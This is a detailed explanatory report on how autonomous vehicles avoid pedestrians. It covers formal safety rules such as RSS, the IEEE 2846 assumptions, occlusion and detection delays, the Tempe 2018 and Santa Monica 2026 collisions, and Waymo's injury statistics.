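For the standing person, the two ranges overlap, so the car always has at least one safe option. For the person who is walking and may speed up, the ranges leave a gap from 1.8 to 6.6 metres in which the car can neither stop nor be sure of passing first. If the car enters this gap at 7 m/s, safety depends on the person stopping. To avoid this, the car has to start braking while the person is still on the pavement, before there is any proof that they will cross.

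### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for pedestrians

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of formal rules proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, relies on pedestrians to help avoid a collision. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that each RSS rule combines a condition the car can check immediately, such as whether it is far enough away, with a "proper response", such as braking. The response must prevent a collision if the car begins it while the condition is true. The proof that it does so assumes that other road users also behave responsibly.

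*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* applies such rules to pedestrians by assigning them routes. Some routes are obvious, such as a zebra crossing or the pavement beside a fast road. On a residential street, where people may walk anywhere, the model limits how quickly a pedestrian can change direction. In an emergency, it assumes the pedestrian will continue in a straight line after their response time. A person standing still has a possible route in every direction.

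The model also specifies who has priority. Pedestrians have it on a typical residential street, and traffic lights determine it at a signalled crossing. On some roads with pavements, cars have priority and do not have to allow for someone suddenly running into the road. To follow Rule H2, a British developer would have to make an exception at side roads for people waiting at the kerb.

If the pedestrian has priority, the car must always be able to stop before reaching the pedestrian's route, even if it accelerates throughout its response time. Hasuo gives example values for one car following another, with a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking at 4 m/s². With these values, a car at 7 m/s has to begin its proper response at least 9.4 metres from the pedestrian's route.

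The principle that "right of way is given, not taken" also protects pedestrians who don't have priority. Suppose a pedestrian faces a red light at a zebra crossing while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed, on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is at a safe distance, it must brake. If the car is too close to stop and hits the pedestrian, it is not responsible under RSS.

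Another example is a pedestrian standing in a residential road. In the model, they might accelerate at 2 m/s² for a response time of half a second, and then slow down at the same rate. They would travel 25 centimetres while accelerating and another 25 while stopping, so the car has to stay outside a circle with a radius of 50 centimetres.

If someone is running along a residential road at 10 km/h (about 2.7 m/s), the paper says a car should not enter their route less than roughly 15 metres away from them. If the car enters from further away and the runner fails to stop and hits it, the runner is responsible. The paper says it uses the same values as for the standing pedestrian, but these give a distance of only about five metres. The runner would need 15 metres if they slowed down at about 0.5 m/s².

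This error matters because the distance determines who is to blame. If a car enters the route ten metres in front of the runner and they collide, the car is to blame under the 15-metre limit and the runner under the five-metre limit.

### Blame and acceptable risk

A car can follow RSS and still hit people. Suppose a fleet of AVs passes ten million pedestrians waiting at red lights, and one in 100,000 steps out too late for the car to stop. The cars would hit up to 100 people without being responsible for any of the collisions. Slowing down near the crossing might prevent some and make others less severe, but RSS doesn't require it while the pedestrian stays on the pavement.

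Critics can therefore object that RSS assigns blame without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Hasuo presents assigning liability as one use of RSS. A vehicle that follows the principles is not responsible for an accident, which gives manufacturers a clearer limit on their liability. But a regulator can't use that limit to estimate how many people the cars are likely to injure.

No car can guarantee that there will be no collisions. A stationary car can't stop others from driving into it, and a car that allowed for every physically possible movement would hardly be able to drive. Any workable rule has to assume limits on movement, and RSS states them openly. RSS also requires a car to avoid a collision that would be someone else's fault if the car can do so without causing another. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that regulators should help to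 set the limits, so they could choose stricter values where children are common.

The paper also argues that testing alone can't establish that an AV's risk is very low. Showing that an AV causes no more than one death per billion hours would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and a software change could mean starting again.

This reply makes a convincing case for explicit rules, but it does not answer the objection. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how often pedestrians exceed the assumed limits, how often a collision follows and how badly it injures them. Researchers have to measure these in traffic. RSS helps by defining which events to count, such as people stepping out inside the safe distance.

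### What IEEE 2846 asks developers to assume

Reachable sets and RSS both need limits on how pedestrians move. IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, establishes which limits developers must consider. It concerns "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate.

An IEEE overview (2022), prepared shortly before the standard's final approval, describes several driving situations, including one where a pedestrian is crossing the road in or near a crosswalk, or starting to. The developer must assume a maximum for the pedestrian's speed, how quickly they change direction and their response time. This situation includes people who cross against a red light. At junctions, the sample assumptions also include how hard a pedestrian might slow down.

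The standard lists these quantities but leaves their values to the developer. The values vary widely in the working group's review of earlier research. The maximum walking speed in one laboratory study was 1.8 m/s, and the maximum for joggers was 4 m/s. For people crossing illegally at junctions, one source gave a maximum of 4.6 m/s, and others gave 12.4 m/s for someone running, which is about the top speed of the world's fastest sprinters.

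Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users’ Behavior From Realistic Data*, looked for suitable limits on pedestrian movement in almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, Germany. They identified 1,464 cases in which a pedestrian crossed in front of a car without using a crosswalk. They took the highest value of each quantity as its limit, which gave a maximum pedestrian speed of 8.24 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 6.45 m/s².

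That acceleration is more than twice the 3.09 m/s² that the original RSS paper gives for the sprinter Usain Bolt, so it probably comes from a tracking error. Taking the maximum of a large dataset lets one bad measurement set the limit for every pedestrian. A developer could instead use a value that covers, say, 99.9% of crossings, but would have to justify ignoring the rest.

The standard's catalogue entry (IEEE, 2022) lists two later documents, including IEEE 2846a-2025, an amendment that adds lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE (2023) also planned for it to explain how developers can combine simple situations into more complex ones. The amendment does not prescribe how an AV should behave in any of these situations. Although its number includes the year 2025, the approved draft was still awaiting formal publication in May 2026 (IEEE, 2026).

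IEEE 3321-2024, published in April 2025, gives guidance on choosing and checking values. It also covers how to decide which road users matter and how to update the assumptions as a situation develops. For example, software might assume that someone walking along the pavement will continue straight, then drop that assumption when they reach the corner and turn towards the road.

According to the scope statements in *WG*, the IEEE working group's web page, the main standard does not cover errors in prediction and perception or guarantee the safety of the overall system. The 2022 overview makes a stronger claim, that IEEE 2846 is the only standard that provides "a framework for acceptable risk". But a framework without numerical values can't determine whether a particular car's risk is acceptable.

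It also leaves the choice of values mostly to industry. In May 2026, all eight voting members of the working group were companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Aurora, and regulators attended only occasionally, as observers. As of January 2022, the group had found comparable assumptions in regulations only for how vehicles brake, not for how pedestrians move.

### How the limits affect traffic

The acceleration limit assumed for pedestrians can determine whether an AV may drive past someone at the kerb at all. The table shows how long a standing person would take to cover the 1.5 metres to the car's path under different limits.

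| Maximum acceleration | Where it comes from | Time to reach the path | Distance covered by a car at 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s² | Default used by Koschi and colleagues | 2.2 s | 15.7 m |
| 2 m/s² | Example values for RSS | 1.2 s | 8.6 m |
| 3.09 m/s² | Estimate for Usain Bolt | 1.0 s | 6.9 m |
| 6.45 m/s² | Highest value found by Certad and colleagues | 0.7 s | 4.8 m |

If the limit is above about 1.2 m/s², there is a range of distances at which the car can neither stop nor be sure of passing first. Under the 2 m/s² limit, this range is 4.1 to 6.6 metres. Slowing down would shorten the range but not remove it, because a slower car also takes longer to pass. To remove it at 7 m/s, the car would need to pass at least 2.5 metres from the person, and few side roads have that much room.

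An AV that had to meet this guarantee would stop for almost everybody standing near a kerb, and on a busy shopping street it might never complete the turn. If the pedestrian's assumed acceleration is limited to 0.6 m/s², the AV can drive past, but the guarantee excludes anyone who sets off faster. RSS uses 2 m/s² and still lets the car pass, because it assumes the pedestrian will stop after half a second. That assumption is reasonable for an adult who has noticed the car, but much less so for a small child.

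### Learning the set from past behaviour

Developers can also make the sets smaller by using recordings of how people walk. Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, with data from a large junction with traffic lights in Tianjin, China. They cut the recorded paths into short pieces and labelled each with a behaviour, such as crossing straight ahead, crossing to the right, crossing illegally or not crossing.

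To predict where a new pedestrian could go, the software selects pieces with the same behaviour that start near the person's position and head within 45 degrees of their direction. It calculates a region that covers all the movements in those pieces, with some allowance for noise. For comparison, the researchers calculated a wider region from all the pieces that started nearby, regardless of behaviour or direction.

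The narrower regions were much smaller than the wider one. For one person at a corner, the region for crossing straight ahead was on average about a tenth of the wider region's size, and the region for crossing to the right was about a fifth. A car whose route crossed the wider region but not the narrower one could continue instead of waiting.

The narrower region was also wrong more often. It contained the person's true position about 91% of the time for predictions more than three seconds ahead, while the wider region levelled off at about 98% for predictions more than six seconds ahead. Most misses probably wouldn't lead to a collision, since the person could be outside the region without being in the car's path, but a miss rate of about 9% is far too high for a region that is supposed to contain every possible position.

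The researchers proved that their region contains every position the person can reach, provided that the software identifies the behaviour correctly and the recordings include the full range of movements for that behaviour. The misses show that these conditions did not always hold in the test. The researchers had also not yet built the classifier that a real car would need to identify the behaviour, and its mistakes could cause more misses.

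Rare behaviour is a particular problem for this method. In one scenario, the size of the region for illegal crossings varied enormously when the researchers repeated the calculation, probably because the selected paths were too few or too different. They also removed data from people moving at less than 0.5 m/s, to exclude those almost stationary beside the crosswalks. This leaves little data on people waiting at the kerb, to whom British drivers should give way.

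### Predicting whether someone will cross

A vehicle can also reduce unnecessary braking by estimating whether the pedestrian intends to cross. Prediction systems base this estimate on how the person has been moving, where they are looking and how close they are to the kerb or a junction.

*Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system, built for a small electric car. It considers three possible destinations, one across the car's path and the others along it in either direction. The software begins with 600 simulated copies of the pedestrian, 200 heading for each destination. Whenever a new measurement arrives, the software gives more weight to the copies that predicted it best. The total weight for each destination gives the probability that the pedestrian is going there.

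The software then takes the most likely destination and predicts a path to it, with a margin for error in the person's position. It separately calculates everywhere the car could be over the next three seconds if it kept driving. If that area overlaps the pedestrian's predicted path, including the margin, the car brakes. The calculation for the car took about 0.1 seconds, so the software could repeat it while driving. The researchers tried the system in simulation and with a real car in an indoor arena, where it braked for a pedestrian about to cross and drove past one walking alongside.

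The paper tests only cases in which the software guessed the destination correctly, as it acknowledges. The design is vulnerable to wrong guesses because it discards every destination except the most likely one. If the software estimates a 55% chance that someone will continue along the pavement and a 45% chance that they will cross in front of the car, it checks only the path along the pavement, and the car keeps driving.

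A safer design would use the estimate only to enlarge the set of places the pedestrian might go. Koschi and colleagues' software allows this, because an intention predictor can make it drop the traffic-rule constraints before the pedestrian breaks a rule. Wrongly predicting that someone will cross delays the car by a few seconds, while missing someone who is about to cross leaves the car no worse off than having no predictor.

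The developer would still have to decide how much evidence the car needs before it gives way. If 20 of 100 people standing at a corner wanted to cross, a predictor that recognised 90% of them and misjudged 10% of the others would make the car give way to 18 of the 20 and stop unnecessarily for eight people. The developer could lower the threshold so that the car also gave way to the remaining two, but it would then stop for more people who didn't want to cross.

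## Detecting the pedestrian in time

In a formal model, "a pedestrian is ahead" is either true or false, but a real car has to determine this from sensor data. At least one sensor must have a view of the person, and the software must pick them out from the background and classify them as a pedestrian. It must also locate them accurately, because an error of half a metre can make someone standing on the pavement appear to be in the road. Finally, it must track them by linking each new measurement to the earlier ones. Without tracking, the software has the person's position but not their walking speed or direction.

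Detecting, classifying and tracking a pedestrian takes up part of the brake delay. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, note that some systems can classify and track a newly detected road user in 0.4 seconds or less. A car at 7 m/s travels 2.8 metres in 0.4 seconds.

### The cost of a flickering detection

Detectors often find a person in one scan and miss them in the next. They also report people who aren't there, so tracking software may require several detections before it treats an object as real. Suppose a lidar scans ten times a second and the software requires three detections in a row. The table shows the average wait if each scan has the same chance of detecting the person.

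| Chance of detection in each scan | Average wait | Distance covered at 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.31 s | 2.1 m |
| 90% | 0.37 s | 2.6 m |
| 70% | 0.64 s | 4.5 m |
| 50% | 1.4 s | 9.8 m |

If the detection rate drops from 90% to 50%, the car travels about seven metres further before detecting the pedestrian, which is more than its emergency stopping distance of 6.6 metres. Real delays could be longer because misses tend to occur in consecutive scans. If a detector can't distinguish a dark coat from a dark van in one scan, it will probably fail in the next scan too.

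Engineers can't use a detector's miss rate on single images alone to work out how many pedestrians a car will miss. A detector that misses 10% of people in each image may find nearly everyone within half a second, or it may miss the same few people in every image.

Once the software is tracking a pedestrian, it can continue the track for a few scans without a new detection. A brief dropout then does little harm, provided that the software has stored where the person was and how they were moving.

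### The 2018 collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with a human operator behind the wheel. The woman was crossing away from any junction or crosswalk.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded. According to the NTSB, the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. The other distances below are estimates based on the recorded speeds.

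| Time before impact | Distance | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 108 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 to 51 m | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 49 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
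| 2.5 s | 47 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. As a result, it treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, and predicted that each would either stay still or travel along the next lane.

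The car could have stopped if the software had predicted her path earlier. At 3.9 seconds before impact, braking at about 3.1 m/s² would have been enough, even with a half-second delay. But Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. Within those limits and with the same delay, the car needed about 52 metres to stop. It passed the last point where it could have stopped in time roughly 2.8 seconds before impact, while the software was still changing its classification of her.

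At 1.2 seconds, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, because the company worried about false alarms. During that second, either the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software didn't warn the operator. It then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It wasn't designed to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision.

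The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The local police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². If it had braked that hard starting half a second after the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at about 27 mph. She might still have died, but the impact would have had less than half the energy.

The operator had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The investigators also found that Uber had an inadequate safety culture and rarely checked what its operators were doing.

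Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. The claim is plausible because the car was then about 76 metres away, but it is Uber's own assessment.

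### Darkness, rain and body size

The Tempe collision happened at night on a lit road, yet the radar detected the woman from more than 100 metres away. The car's lidar had a range of over 100 metres and its long-range radar reached 180 metres. A car turning at 7 m/s needs only about 16 metres to stop gently, so the maximum range of such sensors is rarely the problem at a junction.

Darkness is a bigger problem for ordinary cars, many of which rely on cameras and radar without lidar. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, found in preliminary tests that emergency-braking systems in 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The tests measured detection and braking together,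 so they don't show how often the sensors missed someone.

Rain can delay detection and lengthen the stop. Water on a camera lens blurs the image, and raindrops scatter a lidar's laser pulses.

Children are harder to detect than adults because they are smaller. At the same distance, a child 1.1 metres tall covers about 42% as much of a camera image as a 1.7-metre adult with the same proportions, and so appears the same size as that adult would about one and a half times as far away. The child also reflects fewer lidar pulses, and lower obstacles can hide the child from the sensors.

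In tests on street photographs, camera-based detectors have generally missed children more often than adults. Results for skin tone have varied between studies. Dark skin or clothing can reduce a person's contrast with a dark background, and a detector may also perform worse on groups that appear rarely in its training images. These tests used research detectors on single photographs, whereas a driverless taxi usually combines cameras with lidar and radar and measures each person many times. Engineers therefore can't assume that the taxi has the same gaps, or that it has none.

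### Emergency-braking rules and tests

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't braked hard enough. The Volvo in Tempe had factory-fitted AEB for pedestrians, but it was designed to switch off during tests of Uber's software.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) introduced FMVSS 127, which requires pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) on all new light vehicles. The document cites an estimate by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%.

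Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, explain that cars must brake automatically for a pedestrian at speeds up to 45 mph. In the official tests, held in daylight and darkness, the car must not touch the pedestrian mannequin. The darkness tests matter because 77% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark. In one test, a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction. NHTSA corrected an error in that scenario in November 2024.

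Carmakers originally had until September 2029 to comply. Their trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, with 60 days for public comment after the proposal's official publication. NHTSA (2025) had also announced that it would add pedestrian AEB to its consumer safety ratings in model year 2027, one model year later than planned.

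In 2024, NHTSA argued that the technology was ready because many cars from 2019 and 2020 repeatedly avoided the mannequin in its tests. Two years later, its administrator said that progress had been slower than expected. Both statements can be true, since many cars can do well in some tests even if not every new car can pass all of them. The delay matters because NHTSA had estimated that the standard would eventually save at least 362 lives a year, including vehicle occupants. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that found the delay especially hard to understand when the government was speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles.

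Nearly all new light vehicles in the United States have some form of AEB. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that carmakers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge covering vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. However, the pledge addressed low-speed crashes into the vehicle ahead, so it doesn't guarantee that a car will brake for a pedestrian.

Many countries outside the United States use UN Regulation 152. According to the *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* from 4activeSystems, a supplier of test equipment, the American standard has higher speed thresholds than the UN regulation and the European consumer tests, and requires vehicles to avoid contact.

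Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, runs a test in which a child-sized dummy emerges from behind a large parked vehicle at 5 km/h. The approaching car passes one metre from the parked vehicle, and its score depends on the speeds at which it can avoid the dummy. IIHS has a very similar test. Graubohm and colleagues point out that even young children can run twice as fast as the dummy.

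EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires fully automated vehicles to avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps out with more than a minimum time left before the collision. This minimum rises with the car's speed, so a faster car is required to avoid fewer collisions. If a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstacle, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact. Graubohm and colleagues consider this physically impossible in some cases. A car travelling at 7 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 6.4 metres to slow by that much, so it cannot comply if the pedestrian appears three metres away.

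All of these tests begin with an emergency, and a car's score depends mainly on how it reacts once the pedestrian appears. A car could therefore pass them and still approach every parked van too fast.

### Stopping within the visible distance

Occlusion occurs when a parked vehicle, a wall or another object hides part of the road or pavement from the sensors. Better detection software cannot reveal a person whom none of the sensors can see, so the car's only option is to drive slowly enough to stop if someone appears.

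Let D be the distance from the front of the car to the nearest point where a hidden person could step into its path. The car can stop in time if its stopping distance is no more than D. With brake delay τ and deceleration a, the highest safe speed therefore has the same form as the limit for a fixed trigger distance:

v = √(a²τ² + 2aD) − aτ

If D is 6 metres, the delay is 0.5 seconds and the car brakes at 8 m/s², the highest speed from which it can stop in time is √(16 + 96) − 4, or about 6.6 m/s. The car in the side-road scene travels at 7 m/s, which is slightly too fast. The table compares these values with the more cautious ones that Graubohm and colleagues use.

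| Distance D | Highest speed with 0.5 s delay, 8 m/s² | Highest speed with 1 s delay, 6.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 4.0 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| 6 m | 6.6 m/s | 4.5 m/s |
| 10 m | 9.3 m/s | 6.6 m/s |
| 20 m | 14.3 m/s | 10.9 m/s |

D shrinks as the car approaches a parked van, so the speed limit keeps falling. The limit ends when the sensors have a clear view past the van, or when the car is so close that it will pass before anyone could reach its path.

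The sideways distance between the car and the van therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a hidden person would need t seconds to reach the car's path. At speed v, the front of the car can pass first from any distance up to v·t. The car always has a safe option if this is at least its stopping distance:

v·t ≥ v·τ + v²/(2a)

Dividing by v and rearranging gives v ≤ 2a(t − τ). The next table uses the half-second delay, braking at 8 m/s², and the assumption that the person becomes visible as they come level with the side of the van.

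| Gap between car and van | Highest speed, person walking at 1.6 m/s | Highest speed, child running at 2.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.0 m/s | None |
| 1.5 m | 7.0 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 2 m | 12.0 m/s | 3.4 m/s |
| 3 m | 22.0 m/s | 9.1 m/s |

When the pedestrian is walking, an extra half metre between the car and the van raises the car's safe speed from 2 m/s to 7 m/s. For a running child and a one-metre gap, no speed is low enough, because the child reaches the car's path before the brakes take effect. These speeds prevent only collisions with the front of the car, since a child can run into its side whatever the car's speed.

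Sensor position also helps. A human driver sits roughly two metres behind the front bumper, so a sensor on the front corner can see past a parked van about two metres sooner. At 7 m/s, that gives the car almost 0.3 seconds more to respond.

### Should a car assume that someone is behind every obstacle?

Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car that drives as if a person may be behind every obstacle large enough to hide one. They used a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of one second and braking at 6.5 m/s², none of which is a worst case. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, a car passing one metre from a large camper van had to start slowing about 20 metres before the van and stay below 1 m/s for a short distance. It had to go this slowly because a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers the one-metre gap in little more than 0.6 seconds, which is less than the reaction time.

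In a harder scenario, the car had to pass three camper vans on a narrow street with a gap of only 0.325 metres.

| What the car assumes | Lowest speed limit | Average speed beside the vans | Time for the whole stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is hidden | None | 8.33 m/s | 16.8 s |
| Example values | 0.46 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 29.1 s |
| Extreme values | 0.0064 m/s | 0.52 m/s | 76.0 s |

With the example values, each van would delay the car by about four seconds, so thirty vans would add two minutes to a journey. The car would brake almost to a standstill at every van and could still hit a child who ran faster than 1.6 m/s. The researchers concluded that this behaviour isn't a suitable solution.

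Mobileye, the company behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), had reached a similar conclusion. It calculated that if hidden pedestrians could run as fast as is physically possible, a car would have to drive slower than 1 m/s even five metres from a row of parked cars, which Mobileye called "too defensive".

Graubohm and colleagues argue that Mobileye's rule rejects very slow driving in principle but seems to require it of any company that wants to avoid blame. To avoid responsibility for hitting someone who emerges from behind an obstacle, a car must stop accelerating as soon as the person is visible. Its average speed from then until the collision must also be lower than the pedestrian's. A car that brakes steadily to a halt averages half its starting speed. If the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s, the car must therefore have been travelling at less than 2.8 m/s, or 10 km/h, even if its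 brakes act instantly.

The main argument against assuming a hidden person everywhere is that human drivers don't do this, and traffic would barely move if they did. German law partly supports this behaviour through a principle of trust, which lets drivers generally expect pedestrians to obey the rules. But the principle covers only adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgement, so a driver can't apply it to a person they can't see, who might be a child.

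A company's decision also has wider effects than a single driver's, because if its software doesn't account for hidden pedestrians, every car in the fleet poses the same risk at every parked van. Graubohm and colleagues therefore want the public to help decide which collisions an AV doesn't have to be able to avoid. They also suggest changing streets so that people can't step out from hidden places beside moving traffic, which would reduce the risk without slowing the cars.

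A company could choose a level of caution between these extremes. Its vehicles could always keep as far from parked ones as the road allows, and slow down most where children are likely, such as near schools and playgrounds. To justify the remaining risk, the company would need to know how often people step out from hidden places, as Graubohm and colleagues also say.

### Phantom pedestrians

*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) offers another way to limit the possibilities the car must plan for. Its software finds the edges of the area visible to the car. Wherever a pedestrian route crosses one of those edges, the software adds a "phantom" pedestrian, who could be anywhere along the edge, facing any direction and moving at up to 2 m/s. As with visible people, it then predicts everywhere the phantom could go, and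 the car must avoid those places.

The method avoids extremely slow driving by assuming that phantoms obey traffic law. By default, they may walk on pavements and on crossings where they have priority, but may not run into the road between two parked cars. The guarantee therefore covers only hidden people who behave legally, which excludes the child in the Euro NCAP test. An engineer can relax this assumption, but the car would then have to slow down much more.

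As with visible pedestrians, the assumption works better for a turning car if the map includes a crossing at the mouth of the side road. A phantom pedestrian behind a van at the corner may then legally walk across, so the car must be able to stop before the crossing. This may add little delay because the car is already slowing for the turn. With 6 metres of view, it only has to slow from 7 m/s to 6.6 m/s.

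Koschi and Althoff ran their software in a BMW on four drives of 17 km each near Munich. The software made predictions for 163,715 detected road users and obstacles and 211,863 phantoms. It used a fixed rectangular field of view that left out occlusions, so the drives did not test how well the method handles people hidden behind parked vehicles. Koschi and Althoff planned the car's movements afterwards on a computer because they didn't yet have permission to let the software drive on public roads.

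For the 15,650 pedestrians detected on those drives, the software had to raise the model's limit on pedestrians' speed (2 m/s) in about 6% of cases and its limit on their acceleration (1 m/s²) in about 7%. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations of their assumptions to measurement errors and incomplete maps, but some road users really did break them. The software can adjust the limits for a person it has measured, but not for a phantom. If a hidden child is already running at 3 m/s, the car can detect this only when the child appears.

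The method also assumes that the car detects everyone within its field of view. If the detector misses somebody standing in the open, the software won't add a phantom there, because it treats that space as empty.

### The 2026 collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the events from video recorded by the car and a school security camera. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV.

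The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s). It braked but hit the girl near its front-right headlight. She had come from the car's left, so she had crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

When NHTSA opened an investigation, it reported in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB gives a different account of where the child was hidden from view. Its account is probably more accurate because it came later and draws on the video, but it is also preliminary.

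Carscoops reported that Waymo said its car hit the girl at 6 mph and had reacted faster than a human driver would have. If that speed is right, the car lost almost two-thirds of its speed before the impact. Braking at 8 m/s², it would have slowed that much in about 3.2 metres and needed less than half a metre more to stop.

A slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision. The speed limit was 25 mph, but the car was only about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. If it braked at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay, it must have begun to respond about seven metres from the pedestrian to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph before reaching her. From 15 mph, it could have stopped in 6.2 metres. Investigators haven't published the actual delay or braking rate, so this calculation only illustrates how much a difference of 2 mph can matter.

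Waymo's comparison with a human driver covers what happened after the girl appeared. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough before then, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. A careful driver might already have slowed down beside the queue, so the car could have reacted very fast and still not have been cautious enough. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* notes that this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released its preliminary findings in March 2026.

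## How driverless cars give way in traffic

A single collision, like the one in Santa Monica, can't show how often driverless cars hit people. Waymo publishes the most detailed figures on this. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. They had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, 93% fewer than Waymo would expect from human drivers.

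| Crashes causing an injury | Waymo cars | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Front-to-rear, between vehicles | 88 | 169 | −48% |
| All types | about 182 | about 1,023 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that operators must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

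Seven is a small number, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the human figure of 93 is right, a standard calculation for rare events puts the 95% confidence interval for the reduction at about 85% to 97%.

The human figure is less certain. Without the correction for unreported crashes, it would be about 63, and the reduction would be 89%. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, shows that the choice of streets matters more. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. But its cars had only one pedestrian crash, compared with about four expected for human drivers. The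 confidence interval runs from 97% fewer pedestrian crashes to 69% more, so these data can't show whether Waymo was safer for pedestrians.

Human drivers in this study had about 0.084 pedestrian crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark implies 0.34. Part of the gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest probably comes from the weighting, because Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people walk. At the study's lower rate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes in 271.3 million miles, so Waymo's seven would be about 70% fewer. This check is rough because the cities and years don't match exactly, but it suggests that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, although the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark.

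Both comparisons rely on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. To match police records, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. If a pedestrian jumped out of the car's way and broke a wrist, the injury wouldn't appear in the table.

Teoh and colleagues point out that the human drivers in the benchmark include drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. Doing better than this group is easier than matching the "careful and competent" driver of British law. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on previously mapped urban roads, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

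Another criticism is that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes an injury. Occupancy matters much less in pedestrian crashes because the person at risk is outside the car.

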